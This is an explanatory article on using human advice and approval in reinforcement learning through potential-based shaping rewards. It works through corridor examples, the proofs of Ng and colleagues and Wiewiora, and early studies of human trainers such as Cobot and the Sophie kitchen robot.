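# Human advice and evaluative feedback as potential-based shaping rewards

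## Reinforcement learning, human feedback and shaping rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. A designer defines the task by fixing the reward beforehand, and the correct behaviour is whatever earns the most reward over time. A person can also guide the agent while it learns by pressing a button when they like what they see, pointing out a better action, or stating a rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces this idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people might teach a machine much as they teach a child, and to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959, a proposed program that would learn from what people told it.

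Human teachers usually know things about the task that the agent would take a long time to learn, but they are also slow, inconsistent and sometimes wrong. Researchers who work on human advice and shaping therefore study whether this imperfect help can speed up learning without changing what the agent finally learns to do.

### A robot in a corridor

For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 1, and its goal is cell 5. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that a move left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, or episode. Every other move earns 0. A person nearby has an approval button but has not yet pressed it.

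The robot's current cell is its state, s, and its possible actions, a, are left and right. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin". The environment reward, R, is the reward defined by the task, here the zeros and the single 1, and excludes anything the person adds.

Since rewards arrive at different times, the agent needs one figure by which to compare courses of action. That figure is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

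G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from cell 1 collects its reward on the fourth move, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. If it wastes two moves on the way, the return drops to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The action value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the action values under the optimal policy are:

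| Cell | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.810 | 1.000 |

Right has the larger value in every row, so a robot with this table could pick the larger number at each step. But the differences are small, between 0.07 and 0.19, and they depend on γ. With γ = 1, all eight entries would equal 1, because a robot that steps left can always come back later without losing any reward. With γ = 0, only the move from cell 4 into the goal would have a nonzero value. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point with a very similar five-cell world.

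The robot starts out without the table and has to estimate it. One standard method is Sarsa, whose name spells out the five things each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After every move the robot revises one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The update adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next state and next action. The difference between this sum and the old estimate for the action just taken is the temporal-difference error, shown in square brackets. The old estimate then moves towards the sum by a fraction α of this error, where α is the learning rate.

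Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the robot steps from cell 4 into the goal, Q(4,right) rises from 0 to 0.5, and nothing else in the table changes. If it walks straight to the goal again in the next episode, the move from cell 3 to cell 4 now leads to an action with a positive estimate, so Q(3,right) becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. With each straight walk, the positive estimates extend one cell further back from the goal, reaching cell 1 in the fourth episode.

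To find good actions, the robot must sometimes try ones that look poor. A common rule is to take a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. Murphy explains that when the world is small enough to store the estimates in a table, Sarsa's estimates converge to the optimal values if the robot keeps trying every action in every state while ε shrinks towards zero. The learning rate must also shrink at a suitable pace.

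### Why sparse reward makes help attractive

The corridor has a sparse reward, meaning that almost every move earns a reward of zero. Until the robot first reaches cell 5, every temporal-difference error is zero and it learns nothing. A robot that picks left and right at random needs 20 moves on average to get there, while the direct route takes 4. For a corridor of n cells the random average is n(n − 1), so with 100 cells it is 9,900 moves, compared with 99 for the direct route.

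Real tasks can take far more practice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites OpenAI Five, which learned a video game by playing 180 years' worth of it for each day of training. A person watching the corridor can see the goal from the start, and pressing the button once after the robot's first step to the right gives it something to learn from before it has ever reached cell 5. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes human experts doing the same in large state spaces, where they steer exploration or help an agent move on from a mediocre strategy it has settled on.

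### Evaluative feedback, corrections and general advice

Evaluative feedback is a judgement of what the agent has just done. It may be a number between −1 and 1, "right" or "wrong", or a word of praise, and Najar and Chetouani list buttons, speech, gestures and brain recordings among the channels. If the person presses the button after the robot moves from cell 2 to cell 3, they have approved one action, moving right, in one state, cell 2. Disapproval is less informative when there are more actions to choose from. In the corridor, which has only two actions, "left was bad" amounts to "go right", but a robot arm with twenty possible moves would still have nineteen to try.

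In a correction, the person specifies the better action, such as "right, not left" when the robot has just turned back in cell 3. The agent then doesn't have to search for that action, but the designer has to build a mapping from the person's signals to the agent's actions.

In robotics, a person often corrects the robot by taking over the controls. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a system that records only that the person intervened, not what they did. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training dexterous robots, similarly treats the start of a takeover as a sign of disapproval. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for the last few moves before the takeover. The penalty is largest for the final move and smaller for earlier ones, because blame for those is less certain. A takeover can therefore serve as a correction or as evaluative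 feedback, depending on what information the designer keeps.

General advice, in speech or text, is a rule that covers many states at once, such as "keep going right". Najar and Chetouani point out that such a rule includes the conditions for applying it, so the person need not wait for the right moment to give it. But someone has to think of the relevant situations in advance, and either the person must be able to program or the machine must be able to interpret language. Behboudian and colleagues use an example on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The advice assigns 1 to any move right or down and 0 to any other, which covers about 1,600 combinations of cell and move.

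All three signals can take the form of an advice reward, R_h(s,a), which is a table with one number for each state and action. The button press fills in one entry. A correction can fill in the whole row for a state. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this by giving the action the person suggests a positive number and every other action in that state the same number with a minus sign. General advice can fill in the entire table.

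Terminology in the field is inconsistent. Some authors call evaluative feedback "advice", and some papers list more types of signal. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), an interface for collecting human feedback, has five types, including comparisons between two behaviours and full demonstrations of the task. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) has six.

Whatever the type, the numbers in R_h come from people. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes common problems with human feedback. A person takes time to react, so a press that arrives when the robot is in cell 4 may refer to what it did in cell 3, or to the whole walk so far. People also tend to give less feedback as a session goes on.

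### Shaping rewards

A shaping reward, F, is extra reward that the agent receives during learning, on top of the environment reward:

R′ = R + F

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) emphasises that the agent learns from R′, but its designers still judge the result by R alone. The paper divides the theory into two questions: whether a solution to the shaped problem still solves the original one, and whether the shaped problem is easier. Theorists have firm answers to the first question for certain forms of F, but know much less about the second.

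The simplest choice is to use the person's signal directly as the shaping reward, F = R_h. Suppose the person presses the button after every step right, with each press worth 1, and does nothing when the robot steps left. A robot that walks from cell 1 to the goal earns four presses and the goal reward, a discounted total of about 4.17. A robot that moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever earns a press on every second move, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. The best policy under R′ therefore never reaches the goal, even though the person approved only of correct moves.

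A shaping reward F is policy-invariant if adding it to the reward R leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The best-known way to ensure this is to assign each state a number, called its potential, and set F to the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state.

Shaping presupposes an environment reward, R, that is worth preserving. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods developers use to tune language models, often has no such reward. Instead, people compare pairs of outputs, and a model that predicts their preferences supplies the reward. Bahrpeyma treats this case as reward replacement rather than shaping, since invariance with respect to R has no meaning when R is absent.

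### Where a human signal can enter

Adding R_h to the reward is only one way to use it. Najar and Chetouani find methods that intervene at each of four stages of learning, which are the reward, the action values, the policy and the decision. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi identify nearly the same four stages from a different set of papers. Below, β is the weight given to the human signal.

When human feedback is added to the reward, the agent learns from R + βR_h. The Sarsa update passes approval back to earlier cells just as it passes back the reward for reaching the goal, so approval given in cell 3 also raises the value of moves that lead to cell 3.

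The second entry point is the action values, where the agent uses Q(s,a) + βR_h(s,a) in place of Q(s,a). The rationale is that a person who approves of a move has already considered its later consequences. A press that approves of moving right means that this is the correct action in that state, so adding up future presses would count the same judgement many times. If the person's signal changes a stored estimate only once, later Sarsa updates will gradually erase the change, whereas a bonus applied on every visit will persist.

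The signal can also affect only the choice of action. In action biasing, the agent picks the action with the highest value of the same sum, Q(s,a) + βR_h(s,a), but doesn't store the sum or change the reward or the update rule. Suppose the person mistakenly approves of left in cell 3, so that R_h(3,left) = 1 and R_h(3,right) = 0. With the optimal values in the table above, right leads by 0.171, so the mistake reverses the robot's choice while β exceeds 0.171. During that time, Sarsa's estimates reflect the detour, because Sarsa evaluates the policy the robot follows. The estimates recover if β then fades to zero and the robot keeps exploring.

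Finally, the signal can alter the policy itself. Some agents store their policy directly, as a set of adjustable preferences among actions, and approval can raise the preference for the action just taken. Another approach works with probabilities. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on one such algorithm, Advise, by Griffith and colleagues, which counts how often a trainer has called an action right or wrong. If C is the probability that any one verdict is correct, and Δ is the number of "rights" minus the number of "wrongs", then the probability that the action is a good one is

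C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For a trainer who is correct 80% of the time, two more "rights" than "wrongs" give a probability of 0.94. If the trainer guesses at random, the probability is always 0.5 and the feedback has no effect. The agent multiplies these probabilities by those of the policy it has learned from reward. Najar and Chetouani report that this method outperformed both reward shaping and action biasing. However, the trainer in those experiments was simulated, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works with real people.

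The boundaries between these categories are not firm. For instance, Najar and Chetouani classify action biasing as a change to the policy, while Arzate Cruz and Igarashi classify it as guided exploration. It is more practical to distinguish the methods by how much access they need. Changing action values or a stored policy requires access to the agent's internals, but a person can alter rewards and block actions from outside.

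*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) treats the agent as a black box and shows that a fallible person can still veto actions safely. If the person's estimates of the optimal action values are all within a margin m of the truth, they can forbid every action they rate more than 2m below their top-rated action. This never removes an optimal action, and every remaining action is at most 4m worse than the best. However, the person needs to know their own margin of error to apply this rule.

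Behboudian and colleagues set three requirements for an ideal shaping method. It should accept any advice that a person can express as a reward function, leave the optimal policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good. Meeting all three at once is difficult. A method that ignores the person meets the second requirement, while one that uses the person's button presses as reward meets the first and often the third.

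## Reward loops and the potential form, 1998 to 2003

The standard example of extra reward leading an agent away from its task involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used a version of Sarsa to teach an agent to keep the bicycle upright, then gave it the harder problem of balancing while riding to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their account that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It received reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and no penalty on the rest.

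The two researchers wrote the reward rule before learning began, and no trainer took part in the experiment. But a person who pressed an approval button whenever the bicycle headed for the goal would have produced much the same rewards. From 2012, researchers tested whether real trainers give feedback this way.

### A corridor that the agent never leaves

Treating approval as reward produced the same kind of loop in the five-cell corridor. A shorter corridor, with states 0, 1 and 2 in a row followed by a goal, makes the remedies easier to compare. Entering the goal earns 5 and ends the episode, every other move earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. A move back from state 0 leaves the agent where it is. A trainer gives +1 for each forward move and 0 for each backward move, which the agent receives as ordinary reward.

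Suppose the agent is in state 2. If it finishes, it earns 5 for the goal and 1 for the forward move, a total of 6. If it instead steps back to state 1, forward to state 2, back again and so on forever, it earns

0 + 0.95 × 1 + 0 + 0.95³ × 1 + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 9.74

The loop is worth more than the goal, so the agent never finishes.

Looping yields more reward than finishing here because the approval is so large. If each press were worth b, finishing would yield 5 + b and looping 9.74b, so the agent would finish if b were below about 0.57. But to pick a safe value, the trainer would need to know the goal reward, the discount factor and the layout of the corridor. Klassen gives a version without discounting, in which each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100 and each forward move adds a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then bring a net gain of 1, so an agent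 that repeats them often enough collects more reward than it could by reaching the goal.

An obvious fix is to penalize backward moves as well. This is easy in a corridor, but on a bicycle, or in any space with many routes, the designer must make the penalties match the rewards along every possible path.

### The potential form

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this bookkeeping problem by computing the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ out of the potentials of the two states:

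F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains shaping reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses it when it moves to a state with lower potential. If the agent returns to the state where it started, the gains and losses cancel, whichever path it took. Discounting complicates this slightly because it shrinks later gains and losses.

To see what the shaping adds over a whole path, write out the discounted sum for a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

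[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second takes the same amount away. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N moves only the two ends remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

On an endless path the first of these terms shrinks to nothing, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, spell out. What is left is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every course of action from a given state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and averaging over the possible paths gives

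Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the action value under the shaped reward. In a table with one row per state, shaping moves every entry of a row by the same amount. The largest entry stays the largest, so the best action stays the same.

A second derivation, which Klassen sets out from the 1999 paper, works without following whole paths. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

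Q(s,a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the expectation and subtract it again within the maximum:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the shaped problem's Bellman equation, with Q − Φ as the action values. The equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ must be the shaped problem's optimal action values.

Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy. A policy that falls 0.2 short of the best possible return in the original task also falls 0.2 short in the shaped one, which matters because agents in practice rarely reach the exact optimum. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes from 2025, states that shaping also leaves the advantage of each action (its value minus the value of the state) unchanged. The notes credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975, under the name "transformation method".

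In the corridor, the trainer's preference for forward moves suggests potentials of 0, 1 and 2 for the three states. The goal gets 0, for a reason that comes below. The two ways of rewarding progress compare as follows:

| Move | Button as reward | Shaping reward F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 to goal | 1 | −2.00 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −1.05 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

From state 2, finishing is now worth 5 − 2 = 3. The first loop back to state 1 and forward again is worth −1.05 + 0.95 × 0.90 = −0.195. Each later loop counts for 0.95² as much as the one before, so looping forever is worth −0.195 / 0.0975 = −2. Finishing is therefore worth 5 more than looping, the same difference as without shaping, when finishing was worth 5 and looping 0.

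### Loops can still earn something

In the landscape picture a round trip should never show a profit, and Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, does state that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping. With discounting this needs a qualification. By the telescoping sum, a loop of n moves that starts and ends in state s brings

(γⁿ − 1)Φ(s)

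If γ is 1, the total shaping reward around the loop is zero. If γ is below 1, the total has the opposite sign to Φ(s).

Negative potentials are common because "minus the distance to the goal" is a natural choice. Suppose the corridor's potentials are −3, −2 and −1, with 0 at the goal. The loop from state 2 now earns (0.9025 − 1) × (−1) = 0.0975 each time, and an agent that loops forever collects 1 in total. An agent that finishes also collects 1, but in a single step, because entering the goal earns 0.95 × 0 − (−1). Finishing is worth 6 and looping 1, so the gap is again 5. Bahrpeyma draws the same distinction, noting that steps round a cycle can carry positive shaping reward but the total is the same boundary term for every policy.

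The cancellation requires the γ in the formula to match the agent's discount factor. Suppose a programmer leaves γ out and gives a shaping reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with the same potentials of 0, 1 and 2. Finishing from state 2 is still worth 3, but looping forever is worth about −0.51, so the gap shrinks from 5 to about 3.5. The agent in this corridor would still finish, though in a task with a small original gap the error could reverse its choice. Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the designer would then have to tune such a reward to the task's transition probabilities.

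### When no other form is safe

Ng and his coauthors also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates in full. For any set of states, set of actions, discount factor and shaping reward F(s,a,s′), if no potential produces F, then there are transition probabilities and an environment reward for which no policy that is optimal with the shaping is optimal without it. In the undiscounted case, γ = 1, the theorem also requires a final state that the agent can never leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy must eventually reach it. The potential formula does not have to hold in that state.

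The theorem rules out any other form of F that would be safe in every task. Other extra rewards can still be harmless in particular tasks, and a button worth 0.1 does no harm in the corridor because 0.1 is well below 0.57. The theorem also covers only fixed functions of state, action and next state, so it does not directly apply to a trainer who grows tired and presses less often as the session goes on.

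The 1999 proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so any state might follow any other. Designers usually know more: in the corridor, for instance, nobody expects the agent to jump from state 0 to the goal. Jenner and colleagues asked whether such partial knowledge allows other forms of shaping, and found that in a large class of cases it does not. Their result applies when, for any two different states that can follow s, two different actions could lead to them, so that the agent might be able to control which one it reaches. Under this condition, and for γ below 1, the potential form with bounded potentials is still the only additive shaping that is safe for every reward and every compatible set of transitions.

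The corridor meets this condition, so even a designer who knows its layout exactly cannot rely on the button if the goal reward is uncertain. With a reward of 0.1 per press, the agent finishes when the goal reward is 5. If the goal reward is only 0.8, the agent loops, because finishing is worth 0.9 and looping is worth about 0.97.

Jenner and colleagues also describe a test for whether a reward can come from a potential. It compares the discounted totals of two different two-step paths with the same start and the same end. From state 1, the agent can go forward and then back, or back and then forward, and both paths return it to state 1. The button's rewards total 1 on the first path and 0.95 on the second, so no potential can reproduce these rewards. With the potentials 0, 1 and 2, the total is −0.0975 on both paths.

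### Why the goal has potential zero

The proof for endless paths relied on the term γᴺΦ(s_N) going to zero as N grows. When an episode ends after N moves, N is finite and the agent keeps an extra γᴺΦ(s_N). Since the agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends, this extra term can change which policy is best.

Grześ shows this with an agent that can step into either of two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The first state therefore has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), as practically every discount factor in use is.

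A single goal can cause the same problem. Suppose every state of the corridor, including the goal, has a potential of −20. Every move then earns a shaping reward of 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1. From state 2, finishing is worth 5 + 1 = 6, while wandering forever is worth 1 / 0.05 = 20. Setting the goal's potential to 0 raises the value of finishing to 5 + 20 = 25, which restores the gap of 5 between finishing and wandering.

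In earlier work Grześ had proposed a different remedy, giving no shaping reward on the last move. He later showed that this only shifts the problem back by one step, because the leftover becomes the potential of the state before the goal. Counting the potential as zero at whatever state ends the episode does solve the problem. If a program stops every episode after a fixed number of moves, this rule applies to the state the agent is in when time runs out. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that don't end there.

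Ng and colleagues had instead placed a requirement on the shaping rewards in final states and none on the potential. Grześ points out that the agent takes no actions in a final state, so this requirement does not affect the move into it. A nonzero potential in final states is harmless in one case, when γ is 1, every episode ends and all final states share the same potential. The leftover is then a constant and changes no decision. Klassen's undiscounted example meets these conditions and gives the goal a potential of 9.

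The agent receives −2 for reaching the goal in the table above because the potential there is zero. On the way from state 0, it receives 0.95 and then 0.90 for progress, and the last move cancels these rewards. With discounting, the three rewards sum to 0.95 + 0.855 − 1.805 = 0. The shaping reward therefore gives the agent feedback early, when it has little else to learn from, without changing its total reward on this path.

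### What makes a good potential

Policy invariance holds for any potential, even a useless one, so the theorem is no guide to choosing one. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. In the corridor these values are about 4.51, 4.75 and 5. With these as potentials, environment reward and shaping sum to exactly 0 for every forward move and to a negative number for every other move (about −0.49 for stepping back from state 2 and −0.46 from state 1). An agent that looked only one move ahead would then act optimally. A designer who already knew these values would not need a learning agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate of them.

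According to Klassen's summary, Ng and colleagues tried such estimates on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of -1, and each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They reasoned that each attempt to move toward the goal would gain about 0.8 of a square, so their estimate was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that estimate.

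In a second grid, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose with the number of flags collected, from −0.9 to −0.1 times an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. Agents with these potentials learned faster than agents without them, even though the estimates were rough. Halving the potential also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the result is still a potential function.

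### Shaping as a set of starting values

Wiewiora studied how a state potential affects each update a learner makes. He compared two agents that use Q-learning, which is like Sarsa except that its update uses the value of the highest-valued next action instead of the one the agent takes. One agent starts with some table of action values and receives potential-based shaping. The other receives no shaping and starts with the same table, but with Φ(s) added to every entry in the row for s. He proved that if both agents have the same experiences, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

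The proof is by induction. At the start, neither table has changed. If the changes so far are equal, the first agent's next error contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because of the shaping reward. The second agent's error contains the same two terms, γΦ(s′) because its value for the next state started higher by Φ(s′), and −Φ(s) because its value for the current state started higher by Φ(s). The two errors are therefore equal, so the updates are too.

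For example, suppose both agents use a learning rate of 0.5 in the corridor with potentials 0, 1 and 2, and first move from state 1 to state 2. The shaped agent raises its estimate for this action from 0 to 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The other agent raises its estimate from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × (0.95 × 2 − 1) = 1.45, so both estimates rise by 0.45.

The tables still differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a row. Nearly all rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values, including the usual one, which explores at random with a small probability ε, so the two agents behave identically under these rules. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and recommends that programmers working with tables drop the shaping reward and set the starting values instead.

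Under this equivalence, the potential acts as a first guess at the values, which experience then overwrites. In the example, both actions in state 1 start with equal values, so the potential does not affect the agent's first choice there. But trying each action once is enough to separate them, even before the agent has reached the goal, because stepping forward raises that action's estimate by 0.45 and stepping back lowers the other's by 0.5.

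Poor starting values can slow the agent down. Wiewiora cites results on tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the starting values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because every action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated and the agent moves on to others.

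Grześ reaches a related conclusion about R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of the world and plans with it. R-max treats every state it has not yet explored enough as the best possible. Potentials don't alter the optimal plan, so those on well-explored states don't affect where R-max goes, and only those on unexplored states can guide it. He shows that R-max stays optimistic as long as these potentials are zero or more, whereas earlier work required them to be at least as high as the true values.

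### Advice about actions

A potential over states ranks places, but a lot of advice is about actions, such as "steer left when the bicycle leans left". In 2003 Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the method to potentials over states and actions, in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They proposed two forms. The first is look-ahead advice:

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

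Here a′ is the next action, so the agent must settle on it before it can work out the reward for the current one. The sum telescopes as before, but the term that survives now includes the first action:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

This shifts the values in a row by different amounts. An action with a higher potential loses more, so an agent that simply picked the highest shaped value would tend to avoid the actions the advice recommends. Behboudian and colleagues contrast this with potentials over states, which shift the value of every action equally and so do not affect the choice.

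In the corridor, let Φ be 1 for every forward action and 0 for every backward one. The optimal values are then:

| State and action | Q | Q′ | Q′ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, forward | 4.51 | 3.51 | 4.51 |
| 0, back | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| 1, forward | 4.75 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| 1, back | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| 2, forward | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 2, back | 4.51 | 4.51 | 4.51 |

Going back has the higher Q′ in every state. To correct for this, the agent adds the potential back when choosing an action and takes the one with the highest Q′(s,a) + Φ(s,a), which is the original Q(s,a). *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lists this step as a condition for the guarantee to hold. The step is easy to overlook because potentials over states don't need it.

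The same step makes the advice useful from the very first move. A new agent whose estimates are all zero chooses by Φ alone and goes forward at once. Wiewiora's equivalence carries over too. Under Sarsa, the shaped error is

R + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) + γQ′(s′,a′) − Q′(s,a)

Grouping each potential with its action value turns the shaped error into the ordinary Sarsa error for Q′ + Φ. An agent with look-ahead advice that adds the potential back therefore learns and acts identically to an unshaped agent whose action-value table starts at Φ(s,a). Bad advice is equivalent to bad initial values, which continued exploration can correct.

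The second form, look-back advice, uses the previous state and action instead of the next ones:

F = Φ(sₜ,aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)/γ

The agent receives the potential of its current action immediately, and that potential divided by γ is subtracted from its reward on the next move. In the corridor, a forward step adds 1, and the next step, whatever it is, subtracts 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Discounted by one move, that subtraction is worth exactly 1, so the two cancel. From time t onwards, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)/γ. This sum depends on what the agent has already done and is the same for every action it might take now, so nothing has to be added back. As with state potentials, the last action's potential must count as zero when an episode ends, or the agent keeps a reward that is never subtracted.

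Look-back advice has its own drawback. The deduction depends on how the agent reached a state, which the agent's table does not record. Under a fixed policy, the deduction is the same on average for every action in the state, but it varies from visit to visit and makes the estimates noisier.

Both forms require a complete table or formula for Φ(s,a) that stays fixed throughout learning. Methods for potentials that change during learning came later. Programmers supplied the potential functions, as they had supplied the bicycle's progress reward and the distances on the grid, but a person watching an agent learn can judge only the moves they see, one at a time.

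## Human approval and spoken advice added directly to reward, 2001 to 2010

The first agents to learn from live human approval mostly received it as plain reward. Ng, Harada and Russell had published potential-based shaping in 1999, but the researchers who built these agents had a more basic question, whether ordinary people could train a program at all.

### Approval from an online community

LambdaMOO is a text-only online world where users move between rooms, talk, and type verbs such as "hug" to act on one another. *Cobot*, published in 2001 by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program that interacted with the human users there. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, start a topic in one of four ways, begin one of two kinds of "roll call" (a local word game in which users sign up to a shared sentiment), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce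 two users to each other.

Any user could type "reward" or "punish" to give Cobot a positive or negative number. Cobot applied all feedback that arrived before its next action to its latest action, and the learning algorithm passed some of it back to earlier actions. Friendly and unfriendly verbs, such as "hug" and "spank", counted as weaker rewards and punishments. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) mention in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, a longer account of the project, that many users had used these verbs on Cobot long before it could learn from them, so a hug was not always feedback on its latest action.

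Cobot kept a separate policy for each user, because tastes differed and a few enthusiasts would have dominated a shared policy. Each policy was a set of weights linking features of the situation, such as how busy the room was, to the nine actions. Feedback adjusted the weights, and Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies of the users present.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and about 5% of them received any feedback. The 3,171 feedback events came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave 20 or fewer. Cobot's policy stayed close to random for most users. But "User M" supplied 594 events and clearly liked roll calls, and under the policy it learned for her, Cobot chose them 99% of the time. When she entered the room, its behaviour shifted towards her preferences.

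Cobot's average reward fell, though successful reinforcement learning usually makes it rise. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. Users valued novelty, so an action they enjoyed in May could irritate them by August. Users also saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot once it had learned their preferences. User M, for example, gave less and less feedback even as Cobot's policy came to match her tastes.

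Cobot had no environment reward apart from what its users gave it. Approval therefore couldn't distort the task, because approval was the task.

### How people trained a kitchen robot

Sophie, a simulated robot, had to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them, moving the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. The kitchen had around 10,000 states, with two to seven actions in each. "Disasters", such as putting the eggs in the oven, earned a reward of −1 and restarted the attempt. A trainer could also send Sophie any number from −1 to 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse up or down. Sophie learned from these numbers by ordinary Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.75.

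Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to train Sophie and paid them between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone. All but one succeeded, so using approval as reward can work, at least in a small simulated task with motivated trainers. But the experiment mainly tested whether people use a reward button the way the algorithm assumes, and these trainers did not.

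The participants used the button to tell Sophie what to do next. Najar and Chetouani would call this guidance, which concerns future actions, rather than feedback, which concerns past ones. Trainers could attach a message to an object by clicking on it, and the researchers recorded which object they chose, although Sophie's learning algorithm ignored it. For eight of the participants, fewer than half of these messages concerned the object Sophie had last used. The clearest evidence was that 15 of the 18 participants praised the bowl or tray when it stood empty on the shelf and Sophie was facing it. Sophie had done nothing useful with the object yet, so the praise could only mean "pick this up". Q-learning credited the praise to whatever Sophie had just done.

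Participants also gave more praise than criticism, with an average of 69.8% of their messages being positive. Most already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong, so Sophie's improvement doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Some said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have felt ignored and stopped criticising because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to criticism.

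The third finding was that people changed how they trained as they formed a mental model of the learner. Participants sent an average of 0.77 messages per action over a whole session, and the rate rose through the first three quarters, although the researchers had expected a decline based on the Cobot study. Several said they gave more feedback once they realised it was having an effect. Object clicks declined because many participants noticed that the clicks had no effect and stopped using them. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since Sophie's trainers were paid for a single session and Cobot's volunteered over five months. In both, though, the same behaviour could earn a different reward early and late in training.

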